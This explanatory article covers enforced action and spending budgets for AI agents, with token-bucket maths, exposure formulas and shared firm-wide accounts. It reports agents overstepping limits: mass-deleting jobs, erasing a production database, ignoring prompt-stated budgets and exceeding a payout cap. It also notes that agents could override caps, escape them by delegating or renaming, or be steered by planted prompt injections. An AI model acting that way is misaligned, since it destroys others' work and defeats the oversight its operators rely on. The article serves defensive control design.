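# How to set and adjust action budgets for AI agents

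## What an action budget is

An action budget is an enforced limit on how much an AI agent may do or spend before it must stop, slow down or ask for permission. The limit may be a count (20 deletions), a rate (20 deletions an hour) or a cost (five dollars a run), and the number is called the cap. Operators use these limits because agents do much of their work without anyone watching each step, and a malfunctioning agent can repeat a mistake many times a minute. To choose a cap, operators weigh how much the agent needs to do for legitimate work against how much harm a bad run could do. Usage records show the agent's needs fairly soon but are much less informative about the potential harm.

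In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM (large language model) is the kind of program behind chatbots. A tool is any function that the surrounding software runs when the model calls it, such as a web search, a shell command or a server deletion.

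### Where in the loop the check goes

Anthropic's *agent loop*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the cycle. The software sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with text, requests for tool calls, or both. The software runs the calls and feeds the results back, the model replies again, and the loop ends at the first reply that requests no tool. Each pass through the loop is a turn. In the guide's example, an agent fixing failing tests takes four turns. It runs the tests in the first, reads two files in the second, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth. A cap of two turns would have stopped it before the edit.

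Nothing in this cycle guarantees that it will end. It stops when the model produces a final answer, and a stuck model may not produce one for a long time. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reruns an unreliable test all night.

The model requests actions, and other software carries them out. This leaves two natural places for a check. A limit on money, time or model usage belongs just before the software calls the model, and a limit on actions belongs between the model's request and the tool's execution. At that second point, Anthropic lets developers install a hook, a piece of their own code that inspects each tool call and can reject it. If the hook rejects a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. The simplest action budget is a hook that counts tool calls and rejects any over the limit.

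### What to count

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) lists the usual units: language-model tokens, calls to outside services, rounds of the loop, web searches, seconds of computing time and dollars. In the paper's notation, each resource *i* has a budget *b<sub>i</sub>* and a consumption *c<sub>i</sub>(t)* up to time *t*, and a run must keep *c<sub>i</sub>(t)* ≤ *b<sub>i</sub>* for every *i*. The run ends when any one resource runs out.

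Rounds and tool calls are the easiest to count but the least informative, since an agent may read one line in one round and a whole archive in the next. Tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, track the amount of work more closely, but their price varies by model. Money puts all kinds of usage on one scale. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a cap that adds up model tokens at list price, web searches at $10 per thousand and running time at $0.08 an hour.

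Each unit has its own weaknesses. According to *Budget*, a page in the documentation for Docker's agent software, a model with no known price adds nothing to the dollar total, so an operator who runs a private model has to enter a price by hand. Docker's time limit counts only the time that agents spend working, because a limit on elapsed time would run down while the user was away. A cap on one unit also does not cap another. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, points out that three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) limit the number of calls and so cannot keep a run within a dollar limit.

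All of these measure what the agent consumes, not what it does to other people's property. Deleting a database may take a few dozen tokens and less than a second. Actions that can do harm therefore need their own counts, such as one for deletions and another for payments. The counts should be of objects rather than requests, because an agent with a limit of 20 delete requests an hour, and no limit on objects, could delete everything with one request. *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes how AWS, Amazon's cloud division, limits both for the virtual machines it rents out. AWS keeps one allowance for requests to start or terminate machines and a separate one for the machines affected, so one request for 1,000 machines uses as much of the second allowance as four requests for 250 each.

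### Budget, permission, approval and alert

In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Anthropic engineer Malhotra (2026) describes an agent that cleaned up unused jobs on a shared computing cluster and deleted about 200 jobs after a faulty filter selected all of them. Suppose a similar agent normally finds 12 unused jobs an hour, and one day its filter breaks in the same way. The usual controls then behave very differently.

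| Control | An ordinary hour | The hour the filter breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to delete | The agent deletes 12 jobs | The agent deletes every job |
| No permission to delete | A person deletes 12 jobs | The agent deletes nothing |
| Approval of each deletion | A person answers 12 requests | A person can stop it, if still reading the requests |
| Alert at 20 deletions | The agent deletes 12 jobs | Someone gets a message while the deletions continue |
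| Budget of 20 deletions an hour | The agent deletes 12 jobs | The agent deletes 20 jobs and meets a refusal at the next |

A permission either allows an action or forbids it. Malhotra complains that neither works for an agent like this one, because a permission that is too narrow leaves a human pressing Enter on the agent's behalf, and one wide enough for the work also allows the accident. A budget does not replace the permission, however. In *Agent libOS*, a 2026 design for software that runs agents, a budget limits how much otherwise admissible work may run and "does not authorize that work". The cleanup agent first needs permission to delete jobs, and the budget then limits how much it can use that permission.

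Approval gives the most control per action but takes the most human attention, so Malhotra keeps it for actions that the agent cannot undo or that would do unacceptable damage. An alert, which he calls a tripwire, blocks nothing but can reveal problems that a budget would miss. His team counted the investigations that another agent opened into failed test jobs, and one morning the count rose far above normal. Each investigation looked reasonable alone, but dozens of the failures had the same cause, so the engineers changed the agent's instructions to have it look for a shared cause first. Software products often use the word "limit" both for a control that blocks the next action (a hard limit) and for one that only notifies someone (a soft limit).

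In the last row of the table, the agent still deletes 20 jobs, some of which may be somebody's running work. A counter limits the number of deletions but doesn't check whether each one is a mistake.

### Fixed and refilling budgets

A fixed budget gives each run a single allowance that is not replenished. Docker's budget, for example, counts spending across all messages in a session and resets only when a new session starts. Operators need to know exactly what resets the count. In Anthropic's agent software, if a message is still queued when the agent reaches its turn limit, the turn count restarts but the dollar total does not.

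If an agent runs for weeks, any fixed cap will eventually stop good work. A refilling budget restores the allowance over time. After the mass deletion, a neighbouring team at Anthropic capped deletions per hour this way, with a separate count for each kind of resource and each namespace (a section of the cluster, typically belonging to one user or team).

A common way to build a refilling budget is the token-bucket rule. For example, a bucket might hold at most 20 tokens. Each deletion takes one out, and the software refuses a deletion when the bucket is empty. Tokens return at 20 an hour, or one every three minutes, and any that arrive at a full bucket are lost. If the bucket is full at 9:00 and the agent deletes 20 jobs in the first few seconds, the next deletion has to wait until about 9:03. If the agent then uses every token as it arrives, it will have made 40 deletions by 10:00 and 180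 by 17:00.

The general bound takes one line. At the start of any period the bucket holds at most 20 tokens, *t* hours add at most 20*t* more, and each action removes one, so the agent can take at most

20 + 20*t* actions in *t* hours.

An agent whose budget has capacity *C* and refill rate *r* can take at most *C* + *rt* actions in any period of length *t*. A budget casually described as "20 an hour", with a capacity of 20 and a refill rate of 20 per hour, therefore allows up to 40 deletions in the hour after a quiet spell. A longer quiet spell doesn't raise this limit. After an idle weekend the agent has 20 deletions available, rather than the 960 it would have accumulated without a cap.

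Capacity sets the largest sudden burst, and the refill rate sets the pace that the agent can keep up all day. A capacity of 5 with the same refill would allow 25 deletions in the first hour but never more than 5 at once. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon ECS API* lists separate values for each kind of request to ECS, a service that runs packaged programs. Reading about clusters has a bucket of 50 with a refill of 20 a second, while deleting task definitions, the templates from which jobs start, has a bucket of 5 with a refill of 1 a second. Those values are meant to protect Amazon's service, and an agent's budget should not copy them, since the deletion limit would allow 3,605 deletions in an hour.

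Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes request allowances that refill continuously and a monthly spending cap that resets in full at 00:00 UTC on the first of the month. When an allowance resets on a set date, a customer can use one full allowance just before the reset and another just after.

The word "token" has three unrelated meanings in this field, and the same Anthropic page uses all three. A language-model token is a piece of text. An access token, the kind in Malhotra's title, is a credential string that proves to a server what the caller may do. A bucket token is one unit of allowance.

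### Limits per cycle, per task and per day

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, part of its guidance on agentic systems, recommends using three limits together. A per-cycle limit catches a single runaway loop, a per-task limit caps the total work on one user's request, and a per-day limit catches sustained high usage. AWS does not define a cycle, but the advice makes most sense if it means one stretch of reasoning and tool calls.

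The cleanup agent needs all three limits because each catches a different failure. If the agent gets stuck calling the same listing tool repeatedly, the per-cycle limit stops it within moments. If it keeps starting new cycles without finishing the task, and each cycle stays within its limit, only the per-task limit catches the problem. If a scheduling error launches the agent 300 times in a day, each run may stay within both of those limits, and only the daily limit will be exceeded. Anthropic's session budgets do not prevent this last failure when an operator attaches one to a recurring deployment, because the cap applies to each run rather than to the deployment's total.

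A daily limit alone would be a poor substitute for the other two, because one bad run in the morning could use up the actions that the day's legitimate runs need. AWS also matches the response to the time scale, slowing the agent down when usage stays high for a long time and cutting it off when a single session runs out of control. This engineering advice isn't backed by published measurements, but the reasoning applies to any system where faults can occur at more than one scale.

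### Why the check sits outside the agent

Agents do not reliably keep to a budget that is only written into their instructions, though this is the easiest way to impose one. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents running on GPT-4.1 mini exceeded the budget in 32.8% of tasks, even though the prompt gave them explicit feedback on their costs. Methods that enforced the limit never exceeded it, as expected. Malhotra, an engineer, estimates from practice, not measurement, that a sentence of instruction works about 80% of the time.

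Better models may not close the gap by themselves. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict at each step how much budget they still needed and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Task skill and budget awareness had a correlation of only about 0.35, a rough estimate based on five agents in four environments. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Apple, 2026) found that agents frequently exceeded their budgets when training did not penalize it. Agents trained with rewards tied to the budget learned to adapt, even to budget sizes they had not met in training. Such training makes overspending rarer but does not rule it out, so an operator who needs a guarantee still needs a counter.

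*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) held the enforced cap constant and varied only what coding agents read about it. Adding any sentence, even a placebo, changed the results. Some of the pass-rate gain that *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* reports from cost feedback may therefore come from the extra text. This objection does not apply to the 32.8% figure, which does not depend on a comparison with an empty prompt.

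An action budget also needs protection from tampering. Malhotra's team sends every outgoing request through a proxy, a separate program that counts requests and refuses those over the limit. A prompt injection (text that an attacker plants in material the agent will read) may change what the model tries to do, but it cannot change the proxy's limit. The proxy also has to attach the agent's identity to each request, because an agent that supplied its own name could get a fresh budget by changing it.

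Telling the model its budget is still useful as a second layer, because a model that knows its budget is running out can wrap up its work. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown of language-model tokens and calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Claude may exceed the budget when stopping halfway through an action would be more disruptive than finishing it.

### Why a spending cap can overshoot by one call

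When the budget is in tokens or money, an outside check can measure the cost of a model call only after the call ends. It can refuse the next call but can't stop the one under way, so spending can pass the cap by the cost of one call. Anthropic gives the example of a session with a cap of 50 cents that stops at 53, and notes that when several threads of work share a session, each may overshoot by one request. Ye and Tan report a larger overshoot, in which their monitor halted a runaway agent at 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000. The problem matters more when the cap is small relative to the cost of a single call.

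Operators can leave headroom or set aside the money before each call. *Agent libOS* reserves the most that a call could use, makes the call, and then charges the actual amount. *Token Budgets* estimates the cost beforehand and refuses any call that might not fit, which works only as well as the estimate. With a crude estimator, ten runs spent an average of $0.0090 each against a cap of $0.0054. A more cautious estimator produced no overshoot, but the software will sometimes refuse a call that would have fitted.

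A budget for deletions avoids the problem because the number of jobs in a request can be known in advance. The software must turn the agent's filter into a list of jobs and count them before deleting any.

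## How much damage a budget permits

Malhotra works on Anthropic's continuous integration (CI) systems, which test and merge its engineers' code. The cleanup agent in his talk used a chain of commands to select jobs to delete. One command returned nothing, which removed the filter, so the selection matched every job. The agent deleted roughly 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting about 20 engineers. Some of the jobs were long training runs that may not have saved their progress, so nobody knows how much work is gone for good.

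The agent was trying to tidy up, and it had permission for everything it did because it ran with Malhotra's credentials, which allowed him to delete jobs. The mistake did so much damage because the agent deleted more than two jobs a second. At that pace, a cap of 20 deletions would have stopped it after about nine seconds.

After the accident, the neighbouring team built an hourly cap with an override that people can use in exceptional cases. The override does not work inside an agent's session, where the agent can only ask a person to run the command. Without this restriction the cap would guarantee very little, because an agent that has wrongly concluded that 200 jobs are useless has a reason to override a limit that stops it at 20.

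### Exposure

Exposure is the largest loss that a budget permits before it stops the agent or a person does. For a refilling budget,

exposure = (capacity + refill rate × time until someone notices and stops the agent) × loss per action.

The part in brackets is the token-bucket bound on the number of actions. With a capacity of 20 deletions and a refill of 20 an hour, it gives these figures:

| Time until a person stops the agent | Deletions permitted |
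|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 15 minutes | 25 |
| 1 hour | 40 |
| 8 hours | 180 |
| 63 hours (Friday 17:00 to Monday 8:00) | 1,280 |

After nine hours the total reaches 200, the same as in the original accident. The cap has stretched a 90-second accident to nine hours, which helps only if someone intervenes during that time. A refilling cap therefore needs an alert. The first refusal is a natural trigger, because an agent that normally deletes 12 jobs an hour should rarely reach 20. Anthropic's *Claude on call* (Malhotra, August 2026) describes a rule precise enough to automate, which pages the engineer on call if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment. A rule for the delete budget could page someone at the first refusal, except during a planned clean-out.

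An alert on refused actions misses slow faults. If the agent deletes the wrong jobs at 15 an hour, it is never refused, and it will have deleted 120 by the end of an eight-hour day. To find the fault, someone has to check what the agent deleted or wait for the jobs' owners to complain.

The response time also determines whether the capacity or the refill rate matters more. If someone always responds within five minutes, the refill adds only one or two deletions, and nearly all the possible deletions come from the capacity. If nobody responds for eight hours, the refill contributes 160 of the 180 deletions, and cutting the capacity from 20 to 5 prevents only 15. A team without night cover could lower the refill rate overnight, or not refill an empty bucket until a person has looked at it.

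The formula covers a single counter. The neighbouring team's cap keeps a separate counter for each kind of resource in each namespace, so the damage an agent with wide access can do is the sum of what all the counters it can reach allow. Suppose each of the 20 engineers had a separate namespace containing 10 of the 200 jobs. A cap of 20 per namespace would have let the agent delete all 200. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of jobs. That is right if the jobs shared a few namespaces or if the limit counted everything the agent deleted. An agent that can reach many namespaces also needs a limit on its total across all of them.

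### What one action can cost

Exposure is the largest loss that a budget permits, so it should be based on the worst plausible loss per action rather than the average. The loss from one deletion can range from nothing, for an idle job, to three weeks of computing, for a training run that has saved no progress in that time. The average can understate exposure because a fault may affect mainly the expensive jobs. Suppose one job in 20 is a training run worth $50,000 and the rest are worthless. With a budget of 20 deletions, deleting jobs at random would cost $50,000 on average, but a filter that happened to match only training runs would cost $1 million.

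For some actions, even a cap of one is too high. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took a single call to the company's cloud provider and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also reports. The provider let one call erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Separate backups would have reduced the loss, and an approval step could have prevented it.

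Money is a poor measure of harm, and the PocketOS call would barely have counted against a spending cap. tianpan.co, a personal blog on engineering, contrasts a call of 100 language-model tokens that deletes a customer record with 50,000 tokens of reasoning that affect nothing outside the model. The harmless work uses 500 times as much of a spending cap. A cap also discourages safety checks, because an agent that checks whether each job is still running before deleting it spends more than one that deletes straight away.

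The problem is worse because many systems check spending only between model calls, and one reply can request several actions. If an agent reasons at length and then requests an email, a booking and a payment in the same reply, all three may go through before the software compares the total with the cap. The blog suggests giving each session a second allowance. Actions would use up more of it the harder they are to reverse, and every tool would count as irreversible until someone shows otherwise. The blog offers no data on how well this works, but the default is sensible because a tool that someone forgot to classify is then restricted too much rather than too little.

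### Which actions to count

Another reason to count actions that change something separately is that mistakes in them are more closely associated with failure. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. They divided each agent's actions into those that change the environment, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund, and those that only gather information. For each run, they counted both kinds, compared the counts with those of a successful reference run, and fitted a logistic regression of success on the two differences.

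With three models (Qwen3-Thinking-235B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4), each additional mismatch in the number of state-changing actions cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on the airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on the shop tasks. A mismatch in information-gathering actions cut the odds by less than 10%. State-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of all steps.

These cuts apply to the odds of success, not the probability. A run with an 80% chance of success has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 90% leaves 0.4 to 1, a chance of about 29%, while cutting them by 10% leaves a chance of about 78%.

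The exact sizes are uncertain because *SABER* gives different figures in different places. A later passage reports reductions of 57% to 82% for state-changing actions and 7% to 15% for the others, and an example from the airline tasks gives 96% and 19%. The gap is large in every version, but some of it follows from how the benchmark works. A run on τ-Bench succeeds only if it leaves the records in an accepted state, so an extra refund fails the task almost by definition, while an extra search does not. The regression also compares numbers of actions, so cancelling the wrong booking instead of the right one counts as no mismatch. A missing refund counts as much as an extra one, although a cap could have stopped only the extra one.

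The study is better evidence for which actions to limit than for how many to allow. If about one step in six changes anything, an operator can set a tight limit on writes and a generous one on reads without affecting most of the agent's work. Cuadron and colleagues used the same fact to reduce interruptions. Their safeguard asks the user to confirm only state-changing actions, reminds the model of the rules before each one and trims old text from its context. With the full safeguard, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate on the original airline tasks rose from 49.3% to 63.3%, although a language model played the user who gave the confirmations.

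### Quiet failures and loud ones

Two actions can look alike in the software and still need different limits, because people notice one kind of mistake much sooner than the other. In Malhotra's example, engineers sometimes tell a CI system to skip an unreliable test and re-enable it later. If an agent wrongly re-enables a test, builds fail visibly and a person puts the skip back. But every check still passes when the agent wrongly skips a test, so a bug can reach customers. Malhotra's team lets the agent re-enable tests but reserves skipping for the engineer on call, and the system records each use.

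One shared count for "test changes" would be a mistake, because the exposure formula gives very different results for re-enabling tests and skipping them. Suppose each action has a capacity of 20 and a refill of 20 an hour. If failing builds lead someone to stop the agent within half an hour, it can wrongly re-enable at most 30 tests. If nobody notices a missing test for a week, it can wrongly skip up to 3,380.

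Whether a mistake is visible and whether anyone can undo it are separate questions, as AI Engineer's profile *Sachin Malhotra* points out. *Claude on call* describes a real failure that was quiet but easy to repair, though no agent caused it. A new setting went live one morning, and about 44 tests on a new service stopped running. A colleague reported it to Malhotra at ten that night. Three minutes after Malhotra asked for the setting to be reversed, Claude confirmed that the tests were no longer being skipped. Deleting a running job is the opposite case, since the owner may notice quickly but cannot get the job back.

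Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, combine the two in a formula adapted from bank lending. The severity of a harmful action is its magnitude × (1 − ψ), where ψ is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people can repair each of two mistakes 95% of the time once they notice it. If they notice the first in time in 90% of cases, ψ is 0.86 and about 14% of the damage remains on average. If they notice the second in time in only 20% of cases, ψ is 0.19 and 81% remains. A backup or an undo button therefore prevents much less damage when people rarely notice the mistake in time.

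### The undo test

Malhotra decides how freely an agent may take an action by asking whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself, and how bad the result would be if the action were wrong. If the agent can undo the action and the damage would be acceptable, the system logs the action and lets it proceed. If either condition fails, someone else has to authorize the action, and their reason has to be recorded.

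His team applies this to feature flags, which switch new code on for chosen users. The agent may raise a feature from 0% to 100% of test and internal traffic, watch for bug reports and turn it off. It can propose a release to customers, but the release itself needs a separate production credential, which a person holds.

The test is clear at the extremes but less useful for choosing a cap between them. A running job deleted from another engineer's namespace cannot be recovered, so a strict reading of the test would require approval for every such deletion. Malhotra requires it only beyond the cap. With a cap of 20, the team therefore accepts losing up to 20 irreplaceable jobs, plus whatever the refill adds, in return for not being asked each time. If that is too much, the agent needs separate limits, for example 20 deletions an hour in its own namespace and none in anyone else's. Malhotra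 recommends a smaller allowance for shared namespaces for the same reason.

### The chance of at least one harmful action

Exposure measures the damage from a run that has gone wrong, but not how often that happens. Let *h* be the chance that a step does harm, given that no earlier step did. If *h* is the same at every step, the chance that *K* steps in a row are harmless is (1 − *h*)<sup>*K*</sup>, and the chance of at least one harmful action is

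1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

With *h* = 0.001, this comes to 4.9% for 50 steps, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

Nagaraj and Lee also use this formula, but they incorrectly add that doubling the number of steps raises the chance "super-linearly" when *h* is small. If the chance over *K* steps is *p*, the chance over 2*K* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> = 2*p* − *p*<sup>2</sup>. Doubling the steps therefore at most doubles the chance, and nearly doubles it when *p* is small.

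Doubling the number of steps can more than double the chance of harm if *h* rises during the run. This is a realistic worry, since Cuadron and colleagues report that agents make more errors as the text they must track grows. If *h* is 0.001 for the first 50 steps and 0.003 for the next 50, the chance of harm is 4.9% after 50 steps and 18% after 100. For such an agent, two fresh runs of 50 steps are safer than one run of 100.

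*K* should count only the steps at which harm is possible. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) does this in its analysis, counting "safety-critical opportunities" instead of turns of dialogue. If 16 of an agent's 100 steps change anything, and each of those has a 0.001 chance of doing harm, the chance of harm over the whole run is 1.6%. An operator who applied the same 0.001 to all 100 steps would get 9.5%.

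A cap on deletions per hour barely affects the chance of an isolated error. An agent that normally deletes 12 jobs an hour will still delete 12 under a cap of 20, with the same chance that one of them is wrong. The cap matters once the filter has broken, because nearly every deletion is then a mistake. Multiplying 200 deletions by an error rate of 0.001 would badly underestimate the damage in that case.

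### The largest budget for a given risk

Limiting the length of a run lowers the chance of harm, provided some runs would otherwise go on longer. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) derives the highest limit that keeps this chance below a chosen tolerance. The simple formula above overstates the risk for long budgets, because most runs end before they use the whole budget.

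In Bouke's model, a run is a series of attempts. The run ends when the agent finishes the task, stops safely or does something the operator hasn't approved, or when a monitor stops it. Let *H* be the total chance that the run ends at a given attempt, *e* the part of *H* that comes from unapproved actions, and ε the tolerance. (Bouke writes *h* for *H*, but *h* above covers only harm and corresponds to *e* here.) For the cleanup accident to count as an unapproved action, the operator would have to define the approved set as "jobs that nobody needs" rather than "jobs the agent has permission to delete".

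For harm to occur at attempt *t*, the run must first continue through *t* − 1 attempts, which has probability (1 − *H*)<sup>*t*−1</sup>. Multiplying by *e* and adding up the first *K* attempts gives

chance of harm within *K* attempts = (*e*/*H*) × [1 − (1 − *H*)<sup>*K*</sup>].

Setting this equal to ε, solving for *K* and rounding down gives the largest admissible budget:

*K*<sub>max</sub> = ⌊ln(1 − ε*H*/*e*) / ln(1 − *H*)⌋.

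If *e* = 0.0001, *H* = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, the operator tolerates harm in one run out of 200. The formula gives ln(0.5)/ln(0.99) = 68.97, so the largest budget is 68 attempts. If harm were the only way for a run to end, the largest budget would be 50. The other endings allow 18 more attempts because they stop some runs that might have caused harm later. If the operator tolerated harm in 1% of runs, no limit would be necessary, since even unlimited runs would cause harm only *e*/*H* = 1% of the time. The formula gives the highest limit that meets the operator's tolerance, but the best limit may be lower or higher once the operator also considers the work that a limit blocks.

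The result is very sensitive to *e*. If the true value of *e* is 0.0002 and *H* stays the same, the largest budget falls from 68 attempts to 28. If *e* is 0.00005, no limit is necessary. The operator can estimate *H* quickly, because every completed run supplies an ending, but *e* takes longer, because only one run in 100 ends in harm in the original example. After 100 completed runs, there is a 37% chance that the operator has seen no harmful ones.

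The formula also assumes that *e* and *H* stay the same when the budget changes, but they might not. An agent that knows it has few attempts left may skip its checks to finish in time, or it may give up earlier and do less harm. Suppose an operator estimates *e* = 0.0001 from runs with a budget of 200 and then sets the limit at 68. If the tighter limit raises *e* to 0.0002 while *H* stays at 0.01, the chance of harm is 0.99%, about twice the tolerance. Bouke's remedy is to estimate the chances at each attempt under the budget that will be in force and add them up directly. The operator would then treat 68 as a first guess and estimate the risk again from runs under that limit.

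## Budgets shared by many agents

The exposure formula gives the largest loss that one budget permits. A firm with many agents must also consider what happens if they all use their budgets on the same day. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a firm with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, while the firm tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. On most days the agents buy at different times and stay within that figure. If a price alert gives all fifty a good reason to buy at once, and each places one order at its limit, the firm has committed $2.5 million without any agent breaking a rule.

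The $2.5 million is the face value of the orders. In the paper's simulation, the firm recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so fifty full-size orders would leave about $625,000 at risk, which is still two and a half times what the firm tolerates.

Dividing the $250,000 equally would give each agent $5,000. The median order in the simulation is about $15,000, so an equal split would block most ordinary purchases, even on days when the other agents bought nothing.

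### Why agents go over the limit together

Large numbers of agents would be less of a worry if their mistakes were independent. Suppose each of fifty agents has a 1% chance of going wrong on a given day. If the faults are independent, five or more agents go wrong on about one day in 7,000. If the agents share a flaw that affects all of them at once, all fifty go wrong on one day in 100. The average number of faulty agents per day is 0.5 in both cases, so an operator can't tell from the average how likely many agents are to fail on the same day. Nagaraj and Lee similarly argue that adding more financial agents that run on one model does not spread the risk of an attack that works on that model.

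Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for such common behaviour in 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one of them, AgentDojo, researchers plant malicious instructions in material that agents read. On average, agents took the same external action in 84% of the runs with the same planted instruction, even though their tasks differed. The benchmark's designers wrote those instructions to provoke a particular action, so the figure is better evidence of how many agents one malicious instruction can affect than of how often a firm's agents act together.

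Agents can also exceed a shared limit gradually, without any common trigger. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play customer-service agents at a simulated company. Agents in five roles, such as billing and support, dealt with one customer in turn. Each could pay compensation up to its own approval limit, and company policy capped the customer's total at $40 a quarter. The agents exceeded the $40 cap in 47 of 60 runs, although they could look up earlier payments. Under stronger pressure to perform, they paid more and checked those payments less often.

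After a repair to the workflow, the total stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs. Those runs used only one model, so they provide little evidence about the other nine. The original failures are more informative because they show that giving agents the policy and the payment history is not enough to keep them within a shared limit.

### A shared account, step by step

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a single account for the whole firm, which the software checks before each commitment. It works as follows:

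1. An agent proposes an order. A pricing service that the agent cannot influence estimates the loss that would remain after any recovery, using a figure that the actual loss should exceed only 5% of the time. In the simulation this charge is 52% of the order's value, or $26,000 for a $50,000 order.
2. The software looks up the budgets of the agent, the workflow it belongs to and the firm. For each one, it adds the new charge to the charges for completed orders and for orders still in progress.
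3. If any of the three totals would exceed its budget, the software refuses the order.
4. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three accounts, and the order goes ahead.
5. When the order completes, the reservation becomes a permanent charge for that budget period. If the agent cancels the order, the software releases the reservation.

If every agent proposes a $50,000 order, the first nine use $234,000 of the shared budget and the software refuses the tenth. The remaining $16,000 still covers an order of about $30,000. A person can approve orders beyond the limit, but the software charges them to a separate, recorded allowance, so these approvals never enlarge the ordinary budget.

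The software must check the accounts and reserve the charge in one uninterrupted operation. *Token Budgets* tested a system without this safeguard, in which three sub-agents shared a cap of 60 units and each made a call that used 23. Each sub-agent checked the cap before its call and recorded its usage afterwards, so all three saw an unused budget, and together they used 69 units in each of 30 trials. When the software reserved an estimated 31 units per call and handled one reservation at a time, no trial exceeded the cap. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the overrun happens but not how often it happens in practice. The paper also catalogues 110 reports and requests, 11 of which concern this kind of problem.

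The same test shows that safety can reduce the number of sub-agents able to work. The locked version admitted only one of the three, because two calls estimated at 31 units each would exceed the cap of 60, although two actual calls would have fit. Splitting the cap into three budgets of 20 admitted none. Splitting a cap of 100 gave each sub-agent 33 units, which was enough for all three to work.

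### What the simulation found

The purchasing simulation covers 1,000 time steps. For 50 of them, a price alert raises each agent's chance of proposing an order from 0.05% to 5% per step. The agents propose about 24 orders outside the alert and 125 during it. The 24 orders use roughly 85% of the shared budget, so an operator who had records only from periods without an alert would see no sign that separate limits were unsafe.

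With separate limits, the firm's exposure exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared account, exposure never exceeded the tolerance and averaged 0.48 times that amount. The average is this low because the account charges 52% of each order's value, while the average loss is 25%.

The overdraw under separate limits reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. These multiples grew mostly because the simulation kept the tolerance at $250,000 while adding agents, and each agent contributed about 4.8% of it regardless of how many there were. A firm with 1,000 purchasing agents might well tolerate more than $250,000, but separate limits let the total grow with every new agent, whether or not the firm's tolerance grows too.

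Waiting for losses to appear works less well than reserving in advance. One control halted all the agents once the observed loss reached the tolerance. When losses were observed immediately, the final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance. When they were observed 50 steps late, a delay equal to the length of the alert, the final loss was 2.2 times the tolerance, little better than with separate limits.

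The shared account let through all the ordinary orders placed before the alert but only 14% of the orders placed during it, and many of those it blocked may have been good purchases. Once orders placed during the alert had used up the budget, ordinary orders also had to wait for the next period. Allowing up to 50 approved exceptions per period brought the share of later orders that went through to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure.

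The protection also depends on accurate charges. When the simulation halved them, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When it quadrupled them, the agents could execute only 5% of the value they proposed. Overcharging is easier to discover because people notice refused orders, whereas undercharging may go unnoticed until a loss occurs.

Charges that are right on ordinary days can be too low when a common trigger makes every order harder to recover. A full account covers about $480,000 of orders. If the firm recovers only 25% of their value instead of 75%, it loses $360,000. Under this assumption, the firm exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, with no sign of a problem in the account. The operator cannot estimate the recovery rate for such a day from normal days' purchase records, so it has to assume a pessimistic one.

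### Passing a budget to sub-agents

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, which may do the same in turn. If each new sub-agent received a full budget, an agent could escape its limit by delegating. Ye and Tan rule this out with a conservation law. If agent *j* consumes *c<sub>j</sub>* of some resource and *B* is the budget for the whole system, then

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *c<sub>j</sub>* ≤ *B*,

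and the same must hold for every other resource. They suggest keeping 10–15% of the budget in reserve and dividing the rest equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, or according to what the agents request. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and three workers, an equal split gives 30,000 each. If one worker finishes after using 12,000, its other 18,000 return to a common pool, which then holds 28,000 with the reserve.

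Ye and Tan tested the law on three agents that researched, analysed and reported on fifty topics, and recorded no violations. The test checked whether the budgets given to the agents exceeded the total, which a system can prevent by adding them up. Actual consumption is harder to control. In this experiment, the runaway agent overshot its budget by 16,000 tokens. A 15% reserve on the system's 100,000 tokens would have covered only 15,000, so the system could stay within its total only if the other agents left some of their budgets unused.

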